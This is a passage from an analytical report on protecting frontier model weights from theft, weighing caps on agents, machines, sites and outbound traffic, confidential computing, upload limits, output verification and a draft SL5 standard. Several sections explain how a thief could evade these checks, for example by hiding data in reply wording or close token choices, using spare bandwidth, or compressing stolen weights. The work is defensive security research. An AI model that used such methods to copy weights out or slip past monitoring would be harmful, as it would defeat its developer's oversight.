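The developer would need 530 machines in total, including 47 for the strongest model. That is more than the 469 it needed when the strongest model did everything. With short texts the weaker model would need less hardware, but here its larger caches take up more memory than its smaller weights save. If the weaker model had a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V3's, about 100 machines could be enough.

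The number of copies depends even more on how the operator packs this model, because it fits on a single accelerator:

| Accelerators per replica | Sequences per replica | Copies of the weaker model | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 28 | 483 | 483 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,700 | 675 |
| 1 | 1 | 13,500 | 1,688 |

Few operators would choose the layout in the last row for texts this long, since each accelerator could serve only one agent at a time. For short texts, one accelerator per replica makes sense, and a developer that set up its machines for short tasks might leave them that way. The company's total number of weight copies could then rise sharply while the number of copies of its strongest model fell. Whether the weaker model's weights need equally strong protection depends on what a thief could do with them.

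The developer could also divide the work within each agent, for instance by having all 30,000 agents use the strongest model to plan and the weaker one for everything else. If planning takes a tenth of their model time, the strongest model again has 1,500 active sequences and needs 47 one-machine replicas. The number of agents using the strongest model would still be 30,000.

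## Which thefts depend on the number of machines or sites

A cap on agents may lead a developer to take machines out of service, but this prevents a theft only if the thief would have needed one of those machines, and often the thief wouldn't. Someone with the right administrator's credentials could copy the weights from any machine that holds them, whether there were 470 such machines or 236.

### Matching routes to counts

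The research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Attackers have already used most of them against other kinds of targets. RAND groups them into nine categories by method. The table sorts the main ones by which number most affects a thief's chances.

| Route to the weights | RAND category | Number that matters |
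|---|---|---|
| Missed update or wrong setting on one machine | Running unauthorised code; bypassing the main security system | Machines |
| Forgotten backup, checkpoint or personal copy | Bypassing the main security system | Stored copies |
| Break-in, planted device or tapped cable | Physical access; access to data or networks | Sites |
| Stolen administrator credentials or forged access tokens | Credentials; undermining access control | People and accounts with access |
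| Bribed, threatened or planted employee | Human intelligence | People with access |
| Flaw or backdoor in software that every machine runs | Running unauthorised code; supply chain | None of these |
| Imitating the model from its answers | AI-specific attacks | Answers the thief can collect |

The number of machines matters when one machine is less secure than the rest. The SamSam ransomware, for example, spread between 2015 and 2018 through flaws made public in 2010–2012, because some owners hadn't installed the updates. With 300 machines, it is more likely that someone has missed an update on at least one.

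Forgotten copies have also caused large breaches. RAND cites a stolen laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs had kept personal data on 17.5 million people. Attackers also got user data from Uber by finding backups in a less secure part of its systems. A forgotten copy of model weights could be a leftover training checkpoint or a file that a researcher meant to delete.

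Opportunities for physical attacks depend on the number of sites because each site has its own doors, guards, cleaners and cables. Attackers posing as overnight cleaners once planted keystroke recorders at a Japanese bank's London office. Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers in the fourth break-in there in two years.

More sites can also mean more cables to tap. Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers can target the connections between data centres and intercept the traffic. If every pair of sites has a direct link, four sites have six links and nine sites have 36. (A tap on an encrypted link is useless without the key.)

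Some attacks pick up electrical signals, sounds or radio waves that leak from equipment. According to RAND, many people think these attacks are too slow to capture all of a model's weights, but they could capture an encryption key, which may be only 32 bytes long. If all the sites use the same key, a key stolen from one site could decrypt every copy.

Stolen credentials can give attackers even wider access. In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ broke into Okta, which manages logins for other companies, and gained access to 366 of its customers. In another case, attackers used a single cryptographic key to forge access tokens for email accounts at dozens of organisations. Halving the number of servers the victims owned would not have made either attack much harder.

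The risk from insiders depends on how many people can reach the weights, which may have little to do with the number of machines. Some of the experts RAND interviewed said a developer can't secure its weights unless it drastically cuts the number of people with access, for instance to a few dozen. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. An employee who helps a foreign state may not know it, because recruiters can pretend to represent a business or a cause that the employee supports.

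Guo and Tomlinson's draft from July 2026 contains a more recent list of threats. It covers the computing systems in AI data centres and leaves buildings and staff to separate work. One threat it describes in detail involves the management controller, a small separate computer on each server's motherboard. Administrators use it to restart, update and repair the server remotely, and it works independently of the server's operating system. Researchers have found flaws in these controllers that give an attacker full remote access.

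Each machine has a controller, but the controllers connect to a shared management network, and a data centre often has many servers of the same model. An attacker who gets onto that network with a working exploit may be able to use it on all of those servers, so this threat may not grow with the number of machines.

Guo and Tomlinson also describe AI agents as insiders, because the agents act on their own inside the company's systems. The risk from insiders of this kind is one of the few that may depend directly on the number of agents, although an agent that can only send text to the model has no direct way to copy the weights.

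### A simple model of exposure

Exposure is the chance that an attacker obtains a usable copy of the weights over a certain period, here one year. Let

- q be the chance of a theft through shared systems, such as credentials, an insider or common software
- s be the chance of a successful physical attack at any one site, and S the number of sites
- p be the chance of a successful break-in at any one machine, and m the number of machines from which a thief could take a full copy.

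The developer keeps its weights safe only if every one of these attacks fails. If they are independent, the chance that they all fail is the product of the separate chances, so

exposure = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − s)^S (1 − p)^m

RAND gives some support for this form, noting that very different kinds of attack can often act as independent paths to the weights.

Suppose q is 10%, s is 2%, and the developer has 300 machines at four sites. If p is 0.01%, then

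exposure = 1 − 0.9 × 0.98^4 × 0.9999^300 = 1 − 0.9 × 0.922 × 0.970 = 19.4%

The table shows what happens if the developer changes one or two of these numbers, and what happens if p is ten times higher.

| Situation | Exposure if p = 0.01% | Exposure if p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 machines at four sites | 19.4% | 38.5% |
| 150 machines at four sites | 18.2% | 28.6% |
| 300 machines at one site | 14.4% | 34.7% |
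| 150 machines at one site | 13.1% | 24.1% |
| 300 machines at four sites, with q cut to 5% | 15.0% | 35.1% |
| One machine at one site | 11.8% | 11.9% |

With the lower value of p, moving everything to one site reduces exposure by five percentage points, while halving the number of machines reduces it by about one. With the higher value, halving the number of machines reduces exposure more, by ten points compared with four for moving to one site.

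All of these inputs are invented, and they decide which measure comes out ahead. A quick way to compare two measures is to multiply the number of machines or sites removed by the chance of a successful attack on each:

- halving the machines: 150 × p
- closing three sites: 3 × s = 3 × 2% = 6%

The two are about equal when p is 0.04%. When p is higher, halving the number of machines helps more. If s were 0.5% instead of 2%, the two would be about equal when p is 0.01%.

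Nobody has published measurements that could be used to estimate these chances for a frontier developer. The experts in the RAND study scored most of the 38 attacks from 1 to 5 for feasibility, but the scores apply to a single operation against an average technology company with basic security. Some of the attacks they scored are also only one step towards the weights. Converting the scores into values of q, s and p would make the results look more precise than they are.

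Retired machines that still hold the weight files count towards m. If a cap leads the developer to retire 150 of its 300 machines and nobody deletes the files, m is still 300 and the cap hasn't reduced exposure.

### Where independence fails

Suppose the 0.1% chance of a break-in at each machine comes entirely from a flaw in software that all of them run. Either the attacker finds the flaw and can enter every machine, or the attacker doesn't and can enter none. In that case exposure is

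1 − 0.9 × 0.98^4 × 0.999 = 17.1%

with 300 machines, and it is the same with 150. The original formula gives 38.5% and 28.6%, so it overstates both the total risk and the benefit of halving the machines. A flaw of this kind really belongs in q.

Flaws like this are common enough to matter. RAND cites a finding that after an exploit developer discovers an unknown flaw, the median time until an outsider detects it is five years. Most of the expense is in developing the exploit, so an attacker that already has one can use it on another machine at little extra cost.

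Break-ins can also spread from one machine to others. Hackers who attacked the Sands casino company entered through a poorly protected test server, found a senior systems engineer's credentials on it, and used them to get into the rest of the network. A developer could have a similar weak point on a machine that has never held any weights, and retiring serving machines would not remove it.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend "zero trust" as a defence against such spreading. It requires every user, device and program to prove its identity and permissions for each request, even inside the company's network. They write that this stops an attacker who has compromised one component from stealing the weights. That seems too strong if the component is a machine that needs the weights, but zero trust should make it harder to get from a test server to such a machine. It would also make the model's assumption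 of independence more realistic.

Sites aren't fully independent either. On the day of the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the military sent soldiers into data centres across the country. Sites can also be linked in more ordinary ways, by sharing a cloud company, security contractor or equipment supplier. A developer that spreads its sites over several cloud companies avoids depending on any one of them, but administrators at each company might have access to the weights. So the number of companies that host the model may matter as much as the number of buildings.

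The formula also treats attacks as random, but a thief can choose where to attack. If one of the four sites has much worse security than the others, closing the other three won't help much. Attackers also may not have time to try every machine. If a group can try 50 machines before someone notices, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, its overall chance is about 5% whether the developer has 300 machines or 150.

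### Does splitting the weights protect them?

In an 18-machine group like DeepSeek's, each machine's accelerators hold at most about 9% of the model, so a thief would need the fragments from all 18 machines to run it.

Suppose a thief has broken into one machine, and r is the chance of getting into each further machine, given success so far. The chance of getting all k fragments is then

p × r^(k − 1)

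The result depends almost entirely on r. The table shows how likely a thief with one machine in an 18-machine group is to get the other 17.

| Chance of getting into each further machine (r) | Chance of getting the other 17 |
|---|---|
| 50% | About 1 in 130,000 |
| 90% | 17% |
| 99% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% |

Splitting the weights across machines adds little protection against a thief with administrators' credentials, for whom r is close to 100%. Machines in the same group have to work together on every token, and operators usually give them identical software, put them on the same network and let the same administrators manage all of them. Splitting would be an excellent defence if a thief had to break into each machine separately.

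In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese agents use an insider's administrator access to steal the weights of a leading American model in fragments from 25 servers. If the agents had an independent 10% chance of getting into each server, their chance of getting into all 25 would be one in 10 trillion trillion. With the insider's access, stealing from 25 servers isn't much harder than stealing from five. The scenario illustrates why the number of fragments can be a poor measure of security.

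Splitting the model across machines helps against someone who can reach only one of them, such as a technician with access to a single rack or another customer running a program on the same server. But each machine may also have the complete model in ordinary memory or on its drives, which would weaken this protection.

Moving experts between machines can also help a patient thief. Suppose a machine in the 18-machine group holds 16 of the 256 routed experts in each layer, and the software periodically gives it a new random set. After 50 changes, about 96% of the experts in each layer would have passed through that machine. Real systems move experts according to demand instead of at random, so this would probably take longer.

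A thief might not need every fragment. In a discussion of thefts that work out weights from a model's answers, RAND lists as an open question whether part of a model's weights would be useful to an attacker. That probably depends on which part is missing. A model without half its layers is unlikely to produce anything sensible, but one without a few rarely used experts might still work fairly well. A well-funded thief could also try to retrain the missing part.

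Even with all the pieces, a thief has to know how they fit together. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) studies this problem within a single machine. It assumes an attacker who can copy the raw contents of an accelerator's memory but can't see the records of what is stored where. The attacker also knows the model's design and has one example of a correct input and output, and tries different arrangements of the memory until one reproduces that output.

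The attack worked fairly well against standard software because it stores most weights in long unbroken blocks. Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours. After they shuffled the weights into scattered pages of memory, the attack failed even on 64 MB in the same amount of time. For models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, the shuffling took about 1.6 to 3 seconds and had no measurable effect on speed.

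This defence works only against an attacker outside the serving software. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that someone who controls the machine's operating system could read the records and put the pages back in order. Fragments on different machines have the same problem, because the serving system has to record which machine holds which part, and an administrator can normally read those records.

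### What confidential computing changes

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a machine has to decrypt them before it can use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect them during use as well. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out how a developer could run a model this way (Pattern Labs is an AI security company):

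1. The developer encrypts the weights and puts them in storage. A separate key service holds the decryption key.
2. A serving machine starts the trusted environment, and its hardware produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running there.
3. The key service checks the statement against a list of approved programs. If it matches, the service sends the key in a form that only this environment can read.
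4. The environment decrypts the weights and runs the model.

If this works as intended, an attacker who takes full control of the machine's operating system or the storage system gets only encrypted weights. This lowers p in the model above. Leftover files and backups also stop being usable copies, as long as they are encrypted and the thief can't get the key.

The number of machines matters less when confidential computing works better. If confidential computing reduces p from 0.1% to 0.01% and changes nothing else, exposure with 300 machines at four sites falls from 38.5% to 19.4%. Halving the number of machines instead would reduce exposure by only ten percentage points, and halving it after p has fallen would reduce exposure by only one more point.

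#### Risks from shared systems

The key service becomes an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account at a cloud company. The attacker could find the encrypted weights in storage, edit the key service's rules to allow access, and decrypt them. The attack would be just as easy with one serving machine as with 300.

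One protection is to keep the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights. This is easier when there are few replicas and each runs for a long time. If software starts and stops dozens of replicas a day, the service has to be available nearly all the time. Another option is to generate the key inside the trusted environment and never let it leave, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is difficult to build.

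They also advise against using the same key for too many copies of a model. With a single key, a thief could take an encrypted backup from one place and the key from another. If each copy has its own key, the thief needs the one that matches the stolen copy. Separate keys don't help if the thief can get into the service that holds all of them, because the key to whichever copy was stolen will be there.

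Shared software remains a risk. Every trusted environment may run the same approved program, so a flaw in that program could expose the weights on all the machines. Even after the developer fixes the flaw, an attacker can start the old version, receive the key and exploit the flaw if the key service still accepts that version. An attacker could also tamper with the system that builds the program, or with a supplier's hardware or software.

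Encrypted weights are still worth stealing, because a thief can keep them until someone leaks the key or finds a way to break the encryption.

#### Physical attacks and links between machines

On current accelerators, confidential computing controls who may read the memory but doesn't encrypt its contents. According to Jain and colleagues, encrypting the weights in memory would make the model far too slow. An attacker who can attach probes to the hardware, or bypass the access controls through low-level software, might still recover the weights.

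Confidential computing does help against devices that tap the connection between a server's main processor and its accelerators, because it encrypts the data on that connection. In an earlier attack called Hermes, researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly from this data. A language model's complete weights normally cross the connection only when a machine loads them, so the device has to be in place then. A replica that restarts every day gives the attacker a new opportunity every day.

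Confidential computing may not protect a whole replica, however. Jain and colleagues say that Nvidia's version covers accelerators linked by the company's fast connections, which span at most one rack, but not the ordinary network between racks. A single machine that doesn't support confidential computing is also enough to break a group's protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the connections between accelerators from their analysis.

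The 18-machine layout needs far fewer copies, but its machines sometimes exchange expert weights over a network that confidential computing may not protect. If it doesn't, the operator would have to encrypt this traffic some other way. A one-machine replica has no such traffic while it runs, so the layout with more copies might be easier to protect.

The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step, but in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. Two years later, Jain and colleagues wrote that most models still ran without it, partly because it makes responses 10–20% slower. A developer may have to add replicas to make up for the lost speed.

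### The case for fewer copies

RAND defines five security levels, from protection against amateurs to protection against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. From the second level up, it advises developers to keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. From the third level up, it also advises them to manage weight storage centrally and use dedicated devices for the weights.

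The main argument for this is that a security team can't monitor a copy it doesn't know about. RAND calls centralisation a prerequisite for many other protections. The lost laptop and the Uber backups were dangerous because they were outside the systems the security staff were watching. Deleting one forgotten checkpoint may therefore do more good than retiring 50 well-protected serving machines.

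A developer with fewer sites can also defend each one better. RAND recommends two independent layers of security at the third level, four at the fourth and eight at the fifth. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, 25% would get through two layers but only 0.4% through eight. Guards, inspections and specialised hardware at that standard cost a lot at one site and far more at nine. In the exposure model, closing sites could lower s at those that remain as well as reducing S.

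The argument against relying on fewer machines or sites is that a thief needs only one copy. In the exposure table, even a single machine at a single site leaves a risk of about 12%, of which ten percentage points come from shared systems. If the weights are at one site instead of four, a state can also put all its people and money into attacking that site instead of dividing them.

It is also unclear whether anyone can defend even one copy well enough. RAND judged in 2024 that its highest security level wasn't yet achievable, and some of its experts doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Removing copies is more likely to prevent theft by less capable attackers, who may depend on finding a weak machine or a forgotten file.

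## How the number of agents affects outgoing traffic

The number of agents can affect how long a thief who has broken into a serving machine needs to copy the weights out. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* puts the weights of a frontier model at hundreds of gigabytes or more. An agent's reply is usually a few kilobytes at most. A developer can therefore limit outbound traffic from the protected area so that replies get through but copying the weights is slow.

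The limit on outgoing traffic has to leave room for everything the agents write, so more agents need a higher limit. A higher limit lets a thief take the weights sooner. This is the strongest objection to the view that only machines, sites and people with access matter, because it applies even if the developer never adds a machine.

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* made the case for upload limits in 2024. Model weights are too large to send out unnoticed, unlike most of the files that attackers want, such as emails or source code. The text that agents send to the model doesn't count towards the limit, which helps a lot because coding agents in the *TraceLab* logs sent the model far more text than they got back.

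### The smallest workable limit

If the agents run outside the protected area, every token that the model writes for them has to cross the boundary, so

minimum outbound limit = agents × active fraction × tokens per second × bytes per token

Take the 30,000 agents from the worked count, with half of them active and each active one receiving 20 tokens a second. A token of English text averages about four characters, or 4 bytes:

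30,000 × 0.5 × 20 × 4 = 1,200,000 bytes per second

This is 1.2 MB a second, or about 104 GB a day. At that rate, sending out DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights would take about six and a half days.

| Agents | Minimum limit | Data per day | Time for 671 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.2 MB/s | 104 GB | 6.5 days |
| 15,000 | 0.6 MB/s | 52 GB | 13 days |
| 3,000 | 0.12 MB/s | 10 GB | 65 days |

This formula doesn't include the number of replicas or sites, so the one-machine layout, with 471 copies of the weights, needs the same minimum limit as the 18-machine layout, with 10 copies.

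The size of the file matters as much as the number of agents. With 30,000 agents, each terabyte takes 9.6 days to send, so a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters at 8 bits would take 48 days. A 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 would take a little over three days. A thief who found both that version and a larger one would presumably take the smaller one.

### Why this is a ceiling

The times in the table are the shortest possible, because they assume that all the permitted traffic carries weights. If the limit were exactly 1.2 MB a second and a thief used all of it, 30,000 agents would stop receiving replies for almost a week, and someone would notice within minutes.

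A more careful thief could use only the part of the limit that the agents leave free. Suppose the limit allows for half of the agents being active, but only 14% are. The agents then use 0.34 MB a second, and the thief could send the whole file in nine days using the remaining 0.86 MB a second, without delaying any replies. The developer can make this harder by also watching for unusual amounts of traffic.

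The thief could also hide data in the replies by altering their wording. Redwood Research expects this to be hard to do at a high rate, since users would notice strange or low-quality text. The thief would probably have to use only a small share of the traffic over a long time.

A slow theft gives the developer more chances to discover it. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model this with a fixed chance p of detection each day:

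chance of finishing undetected = (1 − p)^days

Suppose p, the daily chance of detection, is 2% and the thief can use a tenth of the permitted traffic. (Both numbers are invented.) With 30,000 agents, the theft takes 65 days and has a 27% chance of going undetected. With 15,000 agents, it takes 129 days and has a 7% chance. With 3,000 agents, it takes 647 days and has a chance of about one in 470,000. Under these assumptions, cutting both the number of agents and the traffic limit tenfold makes the theft take about ten times as long and over 100,000 times less likely to go undetected.

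### What raises or lowers the limit

The basic calculation covers only plain text. The next table shows how outgoing traffic from 30,000 agents changes when one thing is changed at a time. The message, image and log sizes are assumptions, as is the share of reasoning.

| Change | Minimum limit | Time for 671 GB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 MB/s | 6.5 days |
| Each token leaves in its own 200-byte message | 60 MB/s | 3 hours |
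| Each agent also receives a 1 MB image every hour | 9.5 MB/s | 20 hours |
| Four sites, each with a limit high enough for all the agents | 4.8 MB/s in total | 1.6 days |
| Each of 162 machines also sends out 10 KB of logs a second | 2.8 MB/s | 2.8 days |
| Three quarters of the text is reasoning that stays inside | 0.3 MB/s | 26 days |
| The operator compresses the text to 1 bit per token | 0.04 MB/s | 207 days |

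If a service streams every token separately, each one needs its own addressing and formatting, which can take up far more room than the text. Redwood Research suggests sending about ten tokens at a time and combining the replies to many requests in one message.

The number of machines affects only the row for logs. An operator could avoid most of this traffic by storing and analysing its logs inside the protected area.

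With several sites, the time a thief needs to take the file depends on how the developer sets each site's limit on outgoing traffic. If each of four sites has a quarter of the agents and a quarter of the limit, a thief with access to one site needs 26 days. A thief with access to all four can take a different quarter of the file from each, and still needs six and a half days. But a developer may want any site to be able to take over the work of the others. If each site's limit has room for all 30,000 agents, the thief with access to all four needs only 1.6 days.

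Much of what a model writes is intermediate reasoning, which the user often doesn't need to see. A later comment on the LessWrong version of *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) points out that OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 probably use more computing per token sent to the user than the original GPT-4 did. Agents' work can therefore grow faster than their outgoing text. But if the reasoning stays inside, the serving system has to store it and match it to the right agent, which may need it again at the next step.

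#### Compressing the replies

The last row of the table comes from Redwood Research's main suggestion. The operator trains a weak model, whose loss it could accept, to imitate the strong one, and puts a copy of the weak model on each side of the boundary. Inside, software uses the weak model's predictions to encode the strong model's reply, with very few bits for words that the weak model predicts. Outside, the other copy makes the same predictions and recovers the full text.

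In a small test with open-weight Pythia models, this took less than 1 bit per token, compared with 32 bits for plain text at 4 bytes per token. The test was an easy case because the larger model always chose its most likely next token. Redwood Research hoped that 0.1 bits per token might be possible but thought it would probably require further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably.

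At 1 bit per token, the 30,000 agents would send out about 590 GB in six months, which is less than the size of the weights. A developer could then cap total traffic over the model's whole working life at a level too low for a thief to get the full file out. The proposal gives a 25% chance that this approach could fairly cheaply force thieves to steal the weights physically, and a 60% chance that compressing and limiting the traffic would at least be a useful line of defence.

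Brown and colleagues found that attackers could also compress stolen weights much further than developers do for everyday use, with little loss of quality. If the stolen file were a tenth of the size, the times in the tables above would also be a tenth as long, and the 590 GB of compressed text would be several times larger than the file.

#### Customers and a second boundary

When a developer runs a public service, the number of in-house agents can have very little effect on total outgoing traffic. DeepSeek's service generated 168 billion tokens in one day in February 2025. At 4 bytes per token, that is 672 GB, so a limit high enough to allow this text would also allow the company's 671 GB of weights to leave in a day. Adding 30,000 in-house agents would have raised the traffic by about 15%. An agent cap therefore affects outgoing traffic much more if the developer keeps the model in-house,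 or at least serves customers from a separate protected area.

In-house agents also make a second boundary possible. Redwood Research proposes an inner area for the weights, a middle area next to it where researchers work, and limits on how much data can leave each one. The agents could run in the middle area, because most of their code and test results never need to leave it. If 1% of their text had to go outside, the outer limit would be about 1 GB a day, and the 671 GB of weights would take 21 months to leave. A thief could still move the weights into the middle area in six and a half days. That might be enough for the thief if the middle area has weaker security or enough accelerators to run the model.

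### What Anthropic has deployed

Anthropic introduced limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections called ASL-3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as "preliminary" and more experimental than the other measures, most of which follow established practice. To set the limits, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which also made suspicious traffic easier to detect.

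In the long term, Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough that even a thief who had broken into much of the rest of the system would find it very difficult to take the weights before someone noticed. It also saw the limits as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, if that became necessary.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic put outbound limits first in a list of ten notable security controls and wrote that they make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights more time-consuming and detectable". According to the same report, ASL-3 need not withstand state programmes that specifically target the company, or insiders who have lasting access to systems that process the weights. The controls were still on the list in the next report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic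 had removed caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the limits cover every system that holds weights.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the limits themselves. Without them, nobody outside the company can calculate how long a theft would take or tell whether the limits would fall if the company ran fewer agents.

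In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to put inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had spent less effort on the physical security that such environments would need.

### Checking the model's outputs

An outbound limit controls only the amount of traffic. A developer can also check whether the traffic is what the model would have written, which leaves a thief less room to hide stolen weights in it. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to do this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

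A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the serving software then picks one with the help of pseudo-random numbers. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed. With the same weights, the same text and the same seed, the software should nearly always pick the same token. The check works as follows:

1. The serving machine generates a reply with a known seed.
2. A separate, trusted server runs the model over the finished reply with the same seed.
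3. For each token, the trusted server estimates how likely an honest machine would have been to pick it.
4. The system flags replies with choices that are too unlikely.

The second run takes less time than the first because the server can process the whole reply at once, as it would a prompt. Rinberg and colleagues say this is typically three to ten times faster than generating text.

Even machines that haven't been tampered with occasionally produce different outputs, because tiny rounding differences can tip a close choice between two tokens. A thief could hide data in these close choices. In tests on open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, the best result was for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, where less than 0.5% of the traffic remained usable for smuggling out weights. That would slow a thief down by a factor of more than 200. In Rinberg and colleagues' example of a 1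 TB model whose servers send out 1,000 GB a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

If the same 0.5% applied to the 30,000 agents, a thief could take about 0.5 GB a day, and 671 GB would take three and a half years. A cap of 3,000 agents, with a matching limit, would raise this to 35 years, but the extra time would hardly matter because the model would probably be obsolete after three and a half. The cap would matter if the thief had compressed the weights to a tenth of their size, because it would then raise the time from about four months to three and a half years.

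These figures depend on several assumptions. The trusted server must be out of the thief's reach, so Rinberg and colleagues put it on separate hardware with separate software. It also needs the weights, which adds at least one more copy to protect. The check can't catch a model that reveals its weights as part of its intended behaviour. It also covers only the tokens the model generates, so logs and other files need their own controls.

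The rate of false alarms is also uncertain. The paper's abstract gives it as below 1%, but the main text gives 0.01%. If the rate is per token, the 26 billion tokens that the 30,000 agents receive each day would set off up to 260 million false alarms at 1% and 2.6 million at 0.01%. Either way, the developer would need software to sort through them.

Anthropic's October 2026 update describes a prototype of this approach, which runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, the company began digitally signing all its internal token traffic, which has exposed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic hasn't reported how much hidden data could still get past the prototype, so the factor of 200 is still a result from much smaller models.

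### When a cap on agents helps

A cap on agents reduces the amount of text that has to be sent out, but it slows a thief down only if the developer also lowers the outbound limit. The table shows the possible combinations for a cap of 3,000 agents.

| Agents | Outbound limit | Shortest time for 671 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1.2 MB/s | 6.5 days |
| 3,000 | 1.2 MB/s | 6.5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.12 MB/s | 65 days |
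| 30,000 | 0.12 MB/s | 65 days |

In the second row, the cap may even help the thief. The agents now use only a tenth of the permitted traffic, so the thief could use the other nine tenths to send the whole file in about a week without delaying any replies. Good monitoring would reduce this risk, since a sudden return to the old volume of traffic would look suspicious with so few agents running.

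The developer may also be unable to lower the limit in proportion to the number of agents. In the 18-machine layout, halving the agents made the remaining ones faster, so together they did about 63% of the original work. If they also write 63% as much text, the limit can't go below about 0.76 MB a second. The shortest time for a theft then rises from 6.5 days to about 10, rather than the 13 that halving the limit would give. The limit could fall further if the developer accepted slower agents.

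In the last row, the developer lowers the limit but keeps all its agents. If it sends plain text, each active agent gets 2 tokens a second instead of 20. If it compresses the text to 1 bit per token, all 30,000 agents together need 0.04 MB a second and can work at full speed. The developer could then set the limit below what 3,000 agents sending plain text would need.

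## Choosing what to limit and checking the limit

A rule to protect the weights could cap the number of agents, the tokens they use, the machines that hold readable weights, the sites, or the outgoing data. A machine holds readable weights if the weights on it are unencrypted, or if they are encrypted and it can get the key. The table compares these five limits.

| Limit | What it restrains | How a developer could comply and stay just as exposed | Record that would show compliance |
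|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | How many tasks can go wrong at once | Leave every replica loaded | Harness logs, checked against the credentials that the serving system accepts |
| Tokens | How much work the model does | Leave every replica loaded but less busy | Token counts from the serving system |
| Machines with readable weights | Thefts that need one weak machine | Retire the safest machines and keep the weak ones | Log of key releases, and proof of deletion |
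| Sites | Physical attacks | Count several buildings as one site | List of facilities, confirmed by inspection |
| Outgoing data | Theft over the network | Cap one way out and leave another open | The limiter's settings and traffic counts, and test thefts |

A cap on tokens covers subagents and parallel calls, which a cap on agents can miss. But the rule has to define which tokens count. The median call in the *TraceLab* logs reused about 119,000 tokens of earlier text and produced 214 new ones. If reused text counts, a developer could comply just by giving its agents shorter histories. If only output counts, a model whose tokens average five characters instead of four can write 25% more text under the same cap. The developer in the worked count could also halve its output, from 26 to 13 billion tokens a day, while keeping all 471 copies loaded.

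A limit on the number of machines with readable weights is closer to what matters to a thief, because the developer has to wipe machines to comply. But the number depends on what counts as a machine. A GB300 rack, which has 72 accelerators in 18 servers, could count as one machine or 18. The limit also treats all machines as equally secure. Large developers use several kinds of chip with different protections, and elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* says that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. A developer that retired 100 well-protected machines and kept 50 poorly protected ones would cut the number by two thirds but might hardly reduce its exposure.

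Sites are also hard to define. A developer could close three of its four sites and put up three new buildings next to the fourth. It would then have one address, but intruders could still target four buildings.

A limit on outbound data works even if nobody knows how many copies are inside the boundary. It has to cover every way out, including the management network and any drives that staff carry. The best evidence that it does is probably a test in which the developer's own security staff try to send out a dummy file as large as the weights.

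Combining a limit on machines with an outbound limit looks most useful against theft, because a developer can't meet either limit by leaving its machines idle. The outbound limit also slows a thief who has an administrator's credentials, as long as those credentials don't give control of the limiter.

### The draft SL5 standard

The draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, published in March 2026) combines several of these ideas. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from AI companies and data centres. SL5 is the highest of RAND's five security levels. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It is mainly intended for developers close to fully automating AI research.

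The draft isn't a complete standard. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chip features.

It describes weight enclaves inside a larger area, the SL5 network, which has no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

| | Weight enclave | Rest of the SL5 network |
|---|---|---|
| What runs there | Training, fine-tuning, serving and interpretability research on protected models | Agents' experiments, other research and coding, and lower-risk models |
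| Code | Only programs that have passed testing and carry a digital signature | New code, in confined environments |
| Location | One facility per enclave | Can span several facilities, including offices |
| Connections | Link to the rest of the network, with an outbound limit | Encrypted links between facilities |

The developer itself decides which models are dangerous enough to need this protection.

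#### Why agents' experiments run outside

When an agent runs an experiment, the protected model writes the code inside the enclave. A machine outside the enclave then runs the code with limited privileges.

This separation exists because an experiment is usually new code that no person has fully reviewed. Inside the enclave, that code would run close to the weights and might copy them if it were faulty or malicious. The developer could review every experiment first, but would then lose much of the speed that makes automated research attractive.

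Some experiments have to run inside the enclave because they change the protected model or examine its internal workings. Their code must be tested and signed before it can run, and the draft bans interactive coding there. Researchers often try something, look at the result and change a line, and these rules would make that much slower.

#### One facility per enclave, but no limit on enclaves

Each enclave has to be in a single facility, and enclaves may not connect to each other directly over a network, so an attacker who gets into one has no direct route to the next. Transfers too large for the outbound limit have to travel on encrypted drives.

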